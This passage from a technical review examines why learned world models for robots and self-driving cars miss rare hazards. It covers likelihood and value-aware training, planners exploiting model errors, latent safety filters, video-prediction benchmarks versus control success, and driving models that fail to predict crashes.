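Most world models that predict probabilities learn by maximizing likelihood, the probability they give to what happened. If a model assumes that its error on each pixel follows a bell curve of fixed width, this is the same as minimizing squared error. The loss for an outcome given probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and training reduces the average loss.

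Consider a hazard with a chance of 0.001 per step. Its information content is

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits per step.}$$

Predicting the hazard perfectly, instead of knowing only how often it happens, would improve a model's log-likelihood by at most about 0.011 bits per step. Suppose the background also contains a learnable texture that carries 8 bits per step. If the model has capacity for only one of them, learning the texture improves its log-likelihood about 700 times as much. Likelihood training therefore drops the hazard, whether the hazard causes one unit of harm or 10,000.

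A small average error can still lead to a very bad decision. Suppose a hazard would cause a loss of 10,000 units and has a one in a thousand chance of occurring at each step, but the model predicts a chance of one in a million. The true expected loss is 10 units per step, but under the model it is only 0.01. A precaution that prevents the hazard at a loss of 1 unit per step would be well worth taking, yet a planner relying on this model would skip it. Underrating the hazard this badly raises the model's average prediction error by less than 0.01 bits per step.

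Likelihood offers one protection that squared error lacks, because the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a hazard that appears even once in the data. The example also depends on limited capacity, since a large enough model could learn both the texture and the hazard. But Wei and colleagues warn that in complex environments, limited capacity can leave errors that even infinite data would not remove.

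### Picking the plan with the best prediction

A planner that chooses the highest-rated of many plans tends to choose one that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The highest-rated plan will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be overrated by about 3.2, so comparing more plans makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable.

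The same effect can cause harm even when the model is nearly always right about danger. Suppose there are 200 ways to drive past a pedestrian without braking, all of which end in a collision, and the model has a 1% chance of missing each collision. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of these plans looks safe. If driving past is quicker than braking, the planner will choose that plan. Real errors are rarely independent, since similar plans tend to share them, and this lowers the figure. But a planner that improves a plan in small steps can also move into a region where the model is wrong.

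Researchers call this model exploitation. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, says the optimizer tends to find errors in regions where the model had no training. *CriticJEPA* (2026) likens the effect to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a frozen model learned to rely on grasps that missed a cube, because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the robot's arm anyway. The paper notes that better search can't fix this. Retraining one of the models on the planner's real failures raised the score on harder goals from 66.6% to 84.8%.

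*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies how much model error a planner can tolerate by comparing policy rankings, because a planner only needs to know which policy is better. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but the model ranks the second strictly higher. The main theorem covers any set of policies that allows small continuous adjustments. On such a set, a model must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies unless it reproduces the true ranking or rates all policies the same.

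The title overstates the theorem. An imperfect model that keeps the true ranking isn't exploitable, and the theorem mainly rules out the mild case in which model and reality differ only by ties. It doesn't show that a planner would find the pair that the model ranks in reverse or that the reversal would matter, and it applies only to finite sets of states and actions.

The paper's second result is more useful because it limits the size of the reversals. If the L1 error is 0.01, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most about 15 steps, the model never scores one policy more than 1 unit above another that is really better by more than 1 unit. At ten steps per second, 15 steps is 1.5 seconds of driving. With a horizon of 100 steps, the model can score one policy almost 33 units above another that is really better by the same amount.

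Overoptimistic predictions aren't always a sign that a planner is exploiting the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated navigation task and found that all overpredicted their returns, by about 2 units when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 at 30 steps. The researchers found no evidence that their combined method exploited the model more than planners that sampled plans at random, although following the model's gradients might be expected to increase exploitation. They expected some optimism anyway because of how they had fitted the value function.

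### When likelihood and reward part ways

Objective mismatch is the gap between training a model to predict well and using it to support good actions. The term comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020). *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* tested the problem on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole) and making a two-legged robot run (half-cheetah). The models predicted short lists of positions and speeds, so image quality could not affect the results.

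For 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, Lambert and colleagues compared the likelihood each model gave to test data with the reward a planner earned by using it. On recordings of expert control, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more. On data that covered the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. This makes sense, because such data include many states that a good controller never visits. But it complicates safety testing, because the score that tracked reward better came from expert recordings, which contain few near misses.

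Training longer didn't reliably help either. The researchers trained 50 cartpole models of each type and tested the planner throughout training. For the probabilistic models, reward and prediction score peaked at very different times. The score was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data, but by then reward had started to fall.

The researchers then took a trained cartpole model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions barely changed except around one moment. This shows that high likelihood doesn't guarantee good decisions, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, since the researchers had to search for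 this one.

Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting training data more heavily the closer they were to an expert's path. This improved results when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Performance also fell when the data stayed too close to that path, because the model couldn't cope with small deviations. The method seems poorly suited to safety, where the important data are often far from any expert's path.

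Likelihood still has some value. Wei and colleagues note that learning to predict single steps is optimal in theory if the planner also takes full account of the model's uncertainty, though this is usually intractable. They also describe the mismatch in self-driving cars, where engineers typically develop the part that forecasts other road users separately from the part that controls the car. Both parts can pass their own tests and still fail when combined.

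### Training a model to get values right

A more direct remedy is to penalize prediction errors according to how much they change the value. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name value-aware model learning. For recorded transitions from $s_i$ to $s'_i$ under action $a_i$, a model $\hat p$ and a value function $V$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \left(V(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \hat p(\cdot \mid s_i, a_i)}\left[V(\hat s)\right]\right)^2 .$$

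A mistake in the brickwork doesn't change the value, so it adds nothing to the loss. In the earlier example, leaving out the hazard shifts the expected value by $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ units and adds 100 to the average loss per step, while leaving out the texture adds nothing. A model with little capacity would now keep the hazard.

In practice, value-aware losses tended to do worse than plain likelihood. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to two problems. First, the value function is reliable only near the states it was trained on, but the loss also applies it to whatever the model predicts. Second, a nonsensical prediction can score well if its value matches that of the true state, and the model may be stuck with that prediction when the value function later changes. On a simple pendulum task with neural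 networks, the value-aware loss diverged rapidly while squared error converged.

Their alternative, VaGraM, goes back to squared error but weights each state variable $d$ by the slope of the value function at the true next state:

$$\sum_i \sum_d \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_d}(s'_i)\right)^2 \left(\hat s_{i,d} - s'_{i,d}\right)^2 .$$

If a pedestrian's distance strongly affects the estimated value, VaGraM gives errors in that distance a large weight. It matched leading methods on simulated control tasks and performed better than likelihood training with small models and with irrelevant variables.

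Both losses depend on the value function being right, which is a weakness for safety. If the training data contain no collisions, the learned value may not fall as a pedestrian gets closer, and the losses will then give little weight to errors about the pedestrian. This is one reason to base the weights on an explicit risk function instead. VaGraM's derivation also assumes that prediction errors are small, but a pedestrian vanishing from the prediction is a large error.

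Measuring how far a prediction is from the truth can help too. The L1 norm in the simulation lemma gives the same error whether a pedestrian is predicted ten centimetres out of place or on another street. The Wasserstein distance instead takes into account how far the model has moved the probability. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points to a link between this distance and the worst-case value error, provided that the value changes gradually from state to state. That condition fails around a collision, where ten centimetres can separate a near miss from an injury.

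The usual value-aware losses, which compare samples from the model with recorded outcomes, have a more basic flaw when the model itself is random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that these losses are then uncalibrated, meaning that minimizing them can select a wrong answer even when a right one is available.

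A street example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out with probability $p$, which lowers the value by $C$, and that the model predicts this with probability $q$. Training draws one outcome from the model and compares its value with that of one recorded outcome. The expected loss is

$$C^2\left[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\right] = C^2\left[p + q(1-2p)\right].$$

For any $p$ below one half, the loss is smallest at $q = 0$. Training therefore favours a model in which the pedestrian never steps out, even if the real chance is 40%. This loss was designed to focus on what matters, but it fails in the same way as L1 pixel error, which is minimized by predicting an empty road.

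This happens because the loss also penalizes variation in the model's own predictions. The fix in the 2025 paper is to draw at least two samples from the model, estimate the variance of their values, and subtract it from the loss. In the street example, the subtracted term is $C^2 q(1-q)$, and the loss is then smallest at the correct value, $q = p$.

MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model, also trains its value function with a loss from the same family. With a stochastic model, this causes another error, even if the model is perfect. The loss compares a predicted future with a recorded one, and the pedestrian may step out in one but not in the other. Training then makes the values of the two situations more similar, although one is far more dangerous. Correcting the variance doesn't solve this, so the paper recommends training the value function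 separately.

Most systems of this kind use deterministic models, which predict a single outcome, and the proof doesn't cover them. These models' losses are calibrated, but a deterministic model can get the average value right by predicting one in-between outcome, without ever showing a pedestrian in the road.

### Safety filters that see only what the model keeps

Another approach leaves the planner alone and checks its actions before the robot carries them out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced latent safety filters, which do this inside a world model's compressed state $z$. A classifier $\ell(z)$ gives negative numbers to failures and positive numbers to safe states. Leaving out the discount used in training, the filter then learns a safety value

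$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\right\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. This is the worst moment on the safest available path. A sum of rewards can offset a crash with enough progress, but a minimum can't. If the planner's action leads to a predicted state with too low a safety value, the filter replaces it with a safer action.

Everything in this calculation comes from the model, so the filter can only protect against hazards that the model represents. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) warns that prediction errors can carry over into the safety value. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a model was trained on data that never showed a simulated car entering one of two forbidden regions. In the model's predictions, a car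 driving into that region teleported out to safety. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that the region is harmless.

A model can also miss a hazard because its camera can't see it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. Average accuracy could have hidden this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's images was right about overheating 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and overheated moments counted equally. Guessing would give 50% on that measure.

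The robot needed the infrared camera only during training. When the researchers trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, its filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. The model still couldn't measure the temperature, but it had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely.

A world model sometimes loses information about a hazard that is visible in the camera images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the filter that used the planner's compressed state failed to distinguish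 the two scenes in any pair. The model had learned to predict its own compressed states instead of pixels, so pixel error can't explain the failure.

The filter still looked good on average. The researchers had set its threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. It met its overall target by refusing many actions, including 30.2% of the safe ones.

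| State used by the filter | All dangerous actions accepted | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Planner's state, trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate state, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little, while a separate network trained on the labels alone kept the block. The planner reached 72% of reachable goals with the separate network, compared with 39% when the filter used the planner's own state. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the separate network needed examples already labelled as safe or dangerous.

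Seo and colleagues propose treating a situation as dangerous when several copies of the prediction network predict different outcomes. This can catch the teleporting car, because the forbidden region is unfamiliar. It probably wouldn't catch the missing block, because the model compresses both scenes to nearly the same familiar state, so the copies would make similar predictions.

Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using random actions, and the 2% target is guaranteed only if the dangerous actions met in use resemble those in the calibration data. A planner's actions are not random, and if it searches for plans that look good in a model without the block, it may propose the dangerous ones more often.

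## Do better image scores mean better robot control?

Better image scores sometimes go with better robot control and sometimes with worse, depending on the score, the task and how the planner uses the predictions. The experiments on objective mismatch couldn't settle the question because their models didn't predict images. Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, tested the relationship directly by giving the same planner different video models.

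### One planner, several video models

The VP² benchmark has 11 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing a cube across a table or opening a slide on a desk. Given a picture of the goal, the planner samples many sequences of actions, and the video model predicts the next ten frames for each one. The planner compares these frames with the goal picture, samples again near the sequences that came closest, and carries out the first action of the best one. Then it repeats this from the new camera image. The benchmark judges success by where the objects end up in the simulator, not by how the predictions look. Because the tasks, training recordings and planner stay the same, a consistent difference in success must come from the video model.

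Tian and colleagues trained three versions each of two models, FitVid and SVG′. One version used only squared pixel error as its training loss, and the other two added LPIPS, with weights of 1 and 10. The table shows two of the tasks. In the second, the robot has to push an upright block off the desk.

| Task | Model | Weight of LPIPS in training | FVD (lower is better) | LPIPS × 100 (lower is better) | SSIM × 100 (higher is better) | Success |
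|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open slide | FitVid | 0 | 15.1 | 1.08 | 95.8 | 38% |
| Open slide | FitVid | 1 | 10.2 | 1.08 | 94.9 | 36% |
| Open slide | FitVid | 10 | 9.8 | 1.39 | 93.6 | 13% |
| Open slide | SVG′ | 0 | 22.5 | 1.88 | 90.6 | 58% |
| Open slide | SVG′ | 1 | 4.9 | 2.06 | 89.7 | 10% |
| Open slide | SVG′ | 10 | 22.6 | 2.48 | 88.2 | 10% |
| Upright block | FitVid | 0 | 20.5 | 1.25 | 94.4 | 50% |
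| Upright block | FitVid | 1 | 9.8 | 1.26 | 93.3 | 75% |
| Upright block | FitVid | 10 | 7.3 | 1.30 | 92.8 | 83% |
| Upright block | SVG′ | 0 | 18.3 | 1.68 | 91.3 | 47% |
| Upright block | SVG′ | 1 | 11.0 | 1.58 | 90.9 | 68% |
| Upright block | SVG′ | 10 | 18.9 | 1.76 | 90.4 | 20% |

On the open-slide task, the model with by far the best FVD, 4.9, succeeded only 10% of the time, while a version of the same model with an FVD of 22.5 succeeded 58% of the time. On the upright-block task, FitVid's FVD improved from 20.5 to 7.3 as its success rate rose from 50% to 83%. Someone choosing a model by FVD would have picked one of the two worst models for the open-slide task and the best one for the upright-block task.

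The paired scores were misleading on other tasks. On the open-slide task, SSIM ranked the versions of each model roughly correctly, but it scored every FitVid model above the SVG′ model that succeeded most often. On the upright-block task, FitVid's SSIM and LPIPS both got slightly worse while its success rate improved. On a task where the robot had to push a red button, the three versions of FitVid had nearly the same SSIM, between 97.3 and 97.5, but their success rates ranged from 32% to 82%.

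In one of the failures, the model predicted a sharp video in which the slide moved without the arm touching it. A prediction like this can mislead a planner into not pushing the slide.

An important limit of this test is that the planner itself uses pixel error. For the table tasks, it rates a predicted future by the mean squared error between the predicted frames and the goal picture. For the desk tasks, which include both tasks in the table above, it combines this error with the output of a network trained to recognise success. A model could predict the slide's movement correctly and still do badly because it drew the desk's texture a little differently. This may have put the versions with a heavy LPIPS weight at a disadvantage, since pixel accuracy counted for less in their training. The six models might rank differently with a planner that used only the slide's position.

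To check whether the planner alone caused the failures, Tian and colleagues replaced the video model with the simulator itself. Success was much higher on most tasks, so the learned models were responsible for a large part of the failures. But this check doesn't show that the models would rank the same way with another planner.

### Visual appeal and following actions

Video generators have become far better since 2023. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those that produce better-looking video are also more useful to a robot. In its closed-loop tests, an agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent acts on the plan with the best predicted result before looking again.

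Most of the analysis concerns a task in which the agent moves through a simulated home to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from a bad angle. Without a world model, the agent succeeded in 50.3% of 551 attempts. Adding Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, raised the success rate to 58.3%. Further training Wan2.1 on recordings that paired actions with camera views raised the rate to 62.6%. Stable Video Diffusion, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% after the same kind of training, higher than Wan2.1 without it.

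Zhang and colleagues conclude that how precisely a world model follows the agent's actions matters more than its visual quality. They measured visual quality by averaging the outputs of two networks trained to match people's preferences about images. They measured how well a model follows actions as 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted view and the true one, and models that scored higher on this measure tended to succeed more often.

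That second measure is itself a paired image score. So the result is evidence against choosing a model by how attractive or realistic its videos look, but if anything it supports comparing predictions with the true outcome. The measure also mixes errors in movement with errors in appearance, so a model that turns the camera correctly but draws the wrong wallpaper loses points.

Runway Gen4 doesn't fit the conclusion well. It was the most successful model on this task, at 64.8%, yet it is a commercial generator that took its instructions as text and had no extra training on actions. The extra training also taught the other models what the simulated homes look like, so better control may not explain all of their improvement.

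The gains were much smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best world model raised the success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. The researchers think contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

Even paired scores can be a poor guide to contact. *DexWM-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on tasks for a robot hand with separate fingers. A second network turned each generated video into commands, and a simulated robot carried them out without adjusting to what happened along the way.

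| Model | Takes robot actions as input | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | No | 21.30 | 0.200 | 31.5% |
| Mask2Real-WM | Yes | 20.95 | 0.241 | 57.5% |
| IRASim | Yes | 20.09 | 0.248 | 61.5% |
| Ctrl-World | Yes | 19.02 | 0.251 | 59.0% |
| Cosmos3 | Yes | 18.45 | 0.239 | 41.0% |
| Wan2.2 | No | 13.98 | 0.442 | 14.0% |

FastWAM had the best PSNR and LPIPS but succeeded about half as often as IRASim. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FastWAM, which doesn't receive the robot's actions, while the three most successful models do. But even among the four models that receive them, Cosmos3 had the best LPIPS and the lowest success, though the four LPIPS scores were close. Wan2.2 was last on every measure, so a very bad image score was still a useful warning of poor control.

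Success in simulation didn't reliably predict success on a real robot either. In ten real-robot attempts at each of two tasks, IRASim succeeded 7 times out of 20, while Ctrl-World and Cosmos3 each succeeded 11 times. The samples are small, but the results don't support the ranking found in simulation.

### Recovering the action from the model

A world model can help a planner choose between actions only if its predictions depend on the action. One way to check this is to test whether a second network can recover the action from the model's predictions. Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues did this in *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models* (2019), four years before VP². They trained a network to infer how far a robot's gripper had moved between two predicted frames and scored it by $R^2$. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means no better than always guessing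 the average movement, and a negative score means worse than that.

Two of their video models had similar FVDs, 691 and 728, but $R^2$ scores of 0.87 and −0.06. The second model never received the robot's actions, which helps explain the gap. More surprisingly, actions were easier to recover from the first model's predictions than from real video, which scored 0.82. The researchers suggest that blurring in the background helped the network focus on the arm. So a model can do well on this test by making the action easy to read, without necessarily predicting its consequences correctly.

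In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten encoders, the networks that compress images or video into features for a policy or world model. They trained a small network to recover, from these features, the seven numbers that describe a robot arm's action. To get a PSNR for each encoder, they trained a decoder to redraw the frames from its features or, if the model already generated video, scored that video.

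The models with the highest PSNR had $R^2$ scores of zero or less, so the small network recovered no useful information about the action. Two of them were image compressors, which scored −0.41 and −0.29 even after extra training on recovering actions. Five models with almost the same PSNR, between 19.96 and 20.63 decibels, had $R^2$ scores ranging from 0.16 to 0.84. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video by predicting the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels, scored highest. But VideoMAE, which fills in hidden pixels, reached 0.75. An encoder that learns from video can evidently capture actions even if it learns from pixels.

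These results need careful interpretation because one of the high-PSNR models was a video generator that takes the robot's action as an input. In a matched pair of such generators, adding this input lowered the $R^2$ from 0.26 to −0.32. This may be because, as Yeom and colleagues suggest, a model that receives the action separately doesn't need to store it in its visual features. Such a model might fail this test even if it predicts the action's consequences very well.

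The comparison with PSNR also used only 4 of the 26 tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. When they tested some encoders on all 26, without the extra training on actions, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 0.449 to −0.006 and VideoMAE's from 0.472 to −0.186. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to robot tasks in general. Across all 26 tasks, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.84 higher after training with the correct actions than after training with shuffled ones. This result is firmer and shows where the information about actions comes from, but it isn't evidence about PSNR.

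A better score also didn't guarantee a better policy. The researchers trained a robot policy, π0.5, to predict an encoder's features alongside its usual task, then tested it with altered instructions, objects and surroundings. The policy succeeded 67.5% of the time with features from V-JEPA 2 ($R^2$ of 0.84), 69.0% with features from a video generator ($R^2$ of 0.57), and 68.7% with no added features. Both sets of features helped in one difficult test where objects had moved, raising success from 8% to 23% or 24%, but that gain disappeared when the researchers gave V-JEPA 2's features more weight. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the two sets of features entered training in different ways, so small differences mean little.

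### Testing policies inside a world model

A world model used to test policies, rather than to help a planner, needs to give each policy roughly the success rate it would have in reality. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by training five versions of π0.5 on between 10% and 100% of the available recordings. Each version then acted inside a world model, and a vision-language model judged from the resulting videos whether the task had succeeded. The researchers compared these judgments with success rates in a conventional physics simulator.

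Success rates inside the world model CtrlWorld closely tracked those in the simulator. The match was weaker for Cosmos-Predict 2.5, the other world model tested, even though it scored higher on image quality (0.45 to 0.35), as rated by a network that assesses sharpness and distortion. CtrlWorld scored higher (0.48 to 0.29) on a measure of whether the robot arm followed the correct path. Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the arm's path is a more plausible guide to whether a task succeeds than the sharpness of the picture.

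Both world models also gave the policies higher success rates than the simulator did. This is an example of optimism bias, a tendency to predict success after actions that actually fail. Shang and colleagues suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful recordings. CtrlWorld could therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two policies but not for deciding whether either works often enough to use.

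*WorldArena* also combines 16 measures of video quality into one score. Across the models tested, this score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with how useful the generated videos were for training policies, and only 0.360 with success at planning actions. The decline makes sense because the score rises with visual appeal and vigorous motion, neither of which a planner needs. But the planning test covered only six models, so the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The true relationship could be strong or even negative.

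### Predicting the true state

If image scores are unreliable, an alternative is to measure how well a model captures the positions of objects and the robot. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, found that this predicts a policy's success considerably better than earlier shortcuts did.

They studied nine image encoders. A simulator knows the true state of a scene, so they trained a simple linear layer on each encoder's features to predict that state from an image. It covered each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, the robot's joint angles, and the position of its gripper. Each encoder gets a mark for each part of the state. If its accuracy on that part is $r$, with higher values for better predictions, and the lowest and highest accuracies among the nine encoders are $r_{\text{worst}}$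 and $r_{\text{best}}$, the mark is

$$\frac{r - r_{\text{worst}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{worst}}}.$$

On each part, the best encoder scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An encoder's overall score is its average over all parts.

The researchers then trained a policy on each encoder's features and compared the policy's success with the encoder's score. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across four simulated settings and averaged 0.753. The best earlier method, which tested a policy trained on only five demonstrations per task, had an average correlation of 0.347. The correlation between policy success and how well an encoder's features separate the objects in an image averaged close to zero, although it reached 0.527 in one setting that required precise localisation.

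This is encouraging for safety because the distance to a pedestrian is also part of the true state. But the experiments used image encoders, not video world models, and measured how well they capture the present. Predicting where an object will be in two seconds is harder, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. The method also requires the true state, which is available in a simulator but not on a real street. Dong and colleagues did find a similar correlation when they compared scores from simulation with success on a real robot, using five encoders and two tasks.

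Their results also suggest that it matters which parts of the state go into the score. To test this, they looked at the pairs of encoders that each score put in the wrong order. For each encoder, they recorded the largest difference in policy success among its misordered pairs, then averaged these differences over all encoders, so a lower average is better. In one setting, the average was 0.069 for the full score, or about 7 percentage points of success, compared with 0.032 for object orientation alone and 0.126 for object position alone. In another setting, position did much better than orientation. The full score was a good general choice, but it counts an object's material as heavily as its position, which would make little sense for a car approaching a pedestrian.

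### Task success is not safety

All of these studies judge control mainly by whether the robot completes its task. In VP², a robot would still count as successful if it knocked something off the desk while opening the slide, but not if it stopped because someone's hand was in the way. Success rates also don't measure how severe failures are, so a model could help a robot succeed more often while making its remaining failures more violent. The tasks include pressing buttons, stacking cups and finding objects in a house, and none requires the robot to avoid a person.

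The tests are also too small to rule out rare accidents. Several of the success rates come from about 100 attempts, and the real-robot results for hands come from 10 per task. A robot that caused no accidents in 100 attempts could still have a true accident rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for dropping a cup, but not for a car hitting the pedestrians it meets.

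## Do video models foresee crashes and failed actions?

Video models trained on ordinary recordings usually miss crashes and failed actions, even when the failure is a fraction of a second away. They tend to show a safe or successful ending instead, and this error is hard to detect from their realism scores. The few studies that added recordings of failures to the training data found clear improvements, though it is hard to say how large these would be on a real road.

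### Recordings that end well

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some selection. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how this bias arises in driving data. Collisions are rare, and when danger arises, the driver of the recording car usually brakes or swerves in time. Widely used datasets such as nuScenes therefore contain almost no collisions, and the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely.

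This leaves out the information a planner most needs. Suppose 1,000 recordings show a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and nobody gets hurt in any of them. The driver brakes in 950 and carries on in the other 50 because the pedestrian has clearly stopped. A model could fit all 1,000 recordings perfectly while predicting that carrying on is always safe, even if carrying on in the 950 would have hit the pedestrian. Recording another million encounters wouldn't correct this, because drivers would still brake when carrying on was dangerous.

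Ordinary test clips come from the same sort of recording, so they don't reveal the problem either. If a test set contains no collisions, a model that never predicts one makes no collision errors, and its collision recall (the share of real collisions that it predicts) is undefined.

Robot data have a similar gap. People who record demonstrations usually keep the successful attempts and discard the rest. A model trained on these recordings learns from many examples of a gripper closing and lifting an object, but few of a gripper closing and missing it.

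### Half a second before impact

The survivorship study, published in November 2026, used 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. In every scene, the car carrying the camera was about to crash. The study compared Vista and GEM, two published driving world models, with its own "neutral world model", trained on roughly equal amounts of nuScenes driving and MM-AU footage. Crash clips made up 41% of that model's training samples.

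Each model received a single camera frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video, starting roughly 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the impact. People watched the videos without knowing which model had made them and marked whether a collision occurred.

Vista and GEM showed few collisions from any of the four starting points, though they showed more when started closer to the impact. The table gives the results for the last starting point and for clips without a collision.

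| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision recall, 0.5 seconds before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collision rate, ordinary clips from MM-AU (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collision rate, nuScenes (100 clips) | 1% or less | 1% or less | 1% or less |

Chance can't explain the gap in recall, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 7% to 20% for GEM and from 78% to 91% for the neutral model. Nor can uncertainty about the distant future, because little can happen in half a second. But the researchers generated only one video per scene, so the test can't distinguish a model that never predicts a particular crash from one that predicts it one time in ten. Only the second would be of some use to a planner that sampled many futures.

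The false collision rate is the share of collision-free clips for which a model predicts a collision. It matters because a model that always predicts a crash has perfect recall. The neutral model's 8% is four clips out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. The collision-free clips came from the same kind of dashcam footage as the accidents, so the model probably hadn't just learned to associate such footage with crashes.

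On the collision-free clips, the neutral model matched or beat Vista and GEM on three realism scores: FVD, a version of the same calculation for single frames, and a newer score that uses features from a self-supervised video model. Comparing the three models by realism on ordinary driving would not have revealed how much their collision recall differed. However, the scores came from small samples. The researchers also did not compare the models using PSNR or another paired image score, so the study is stronger evidence against realism scores than against pixel error.

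The neutral model also had an advantage in this test. The 100 scenes came from a part of MM-AU that the researchers had kept out of training, but the model had trained on thousands of other crashes from the same collection. Testing it on accidents from a different source would show how much of its recall depends on the similarity between training and test crashes.

### How the crash disappears

For each video that avoided the crash at the half-second mark, the reviewers also recorded how it did so. In the most common case for both Vista and GEM, the camera car left the path the researchers had given it, for instance by stopping short. In another large group, the gap between the vehicles never closed because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. These two groups accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In the remaining crash-free videos, another road user changed speed or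 direction, or vanished.

In one scene, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, and in GEM's the camera car stops in time. In another scene, the camera car runs into the car ahead. In Vista's video the car ahead keeps pace with the camera car, and in GEM's it accelerates away. The neutral model's videos show the collision in both scenes. The crash-free versions are all plausible traffic, so a realism score would not penalize them much.

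When the camera car leaves its path by stopping, the video doesn't show what would happen if the car kept going, which is the prediction a planner needs.

The path given to the models may also have affected the results. It consisted of four positions, and at about six frames per second the first comes 0.83 seconds after the start. When a prediction starts half a second before the impact, all four positions come after the crash. A car that stops because it has hit something can leave much the same positions as a car that brakes hard, so some of the videos in which the car stops in time may be reasonable readings of the input. However, the neutral model had trained on thousands of paths from real crashes and could have learned to recognize them.

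A planner never has this information, because it proposes a path before anyone knows whether the car will hit something. Tests with planned paths are therefore better evidence of usefulness than the 86% figure.

### The box-guided loss

The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in its training loss as well as its data. It is a diffusion model, which learns by recovering a clean video from a noisy one. It works on a compressed video $z$, where each frame is a 64 by 40 grid of cells with four channels. The usual loss weights every cell equally, so the background dominates it, as in the street example. The box-guided loss gives extra weight to cells inside boxes around other road users.

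To find those cells, the researchers make a video that is white inside the boxes and black elsewhere, and compress it in the same way as the real video. They do the same with an entirely black video. Let $k$ run over every frame, channel and position. If $z^M$ and $z^\varnothing$ are the two compressed results, their squared difference is

$$A_k = \left(z^M_k - z^\varnothing_k\right)^2 .$$

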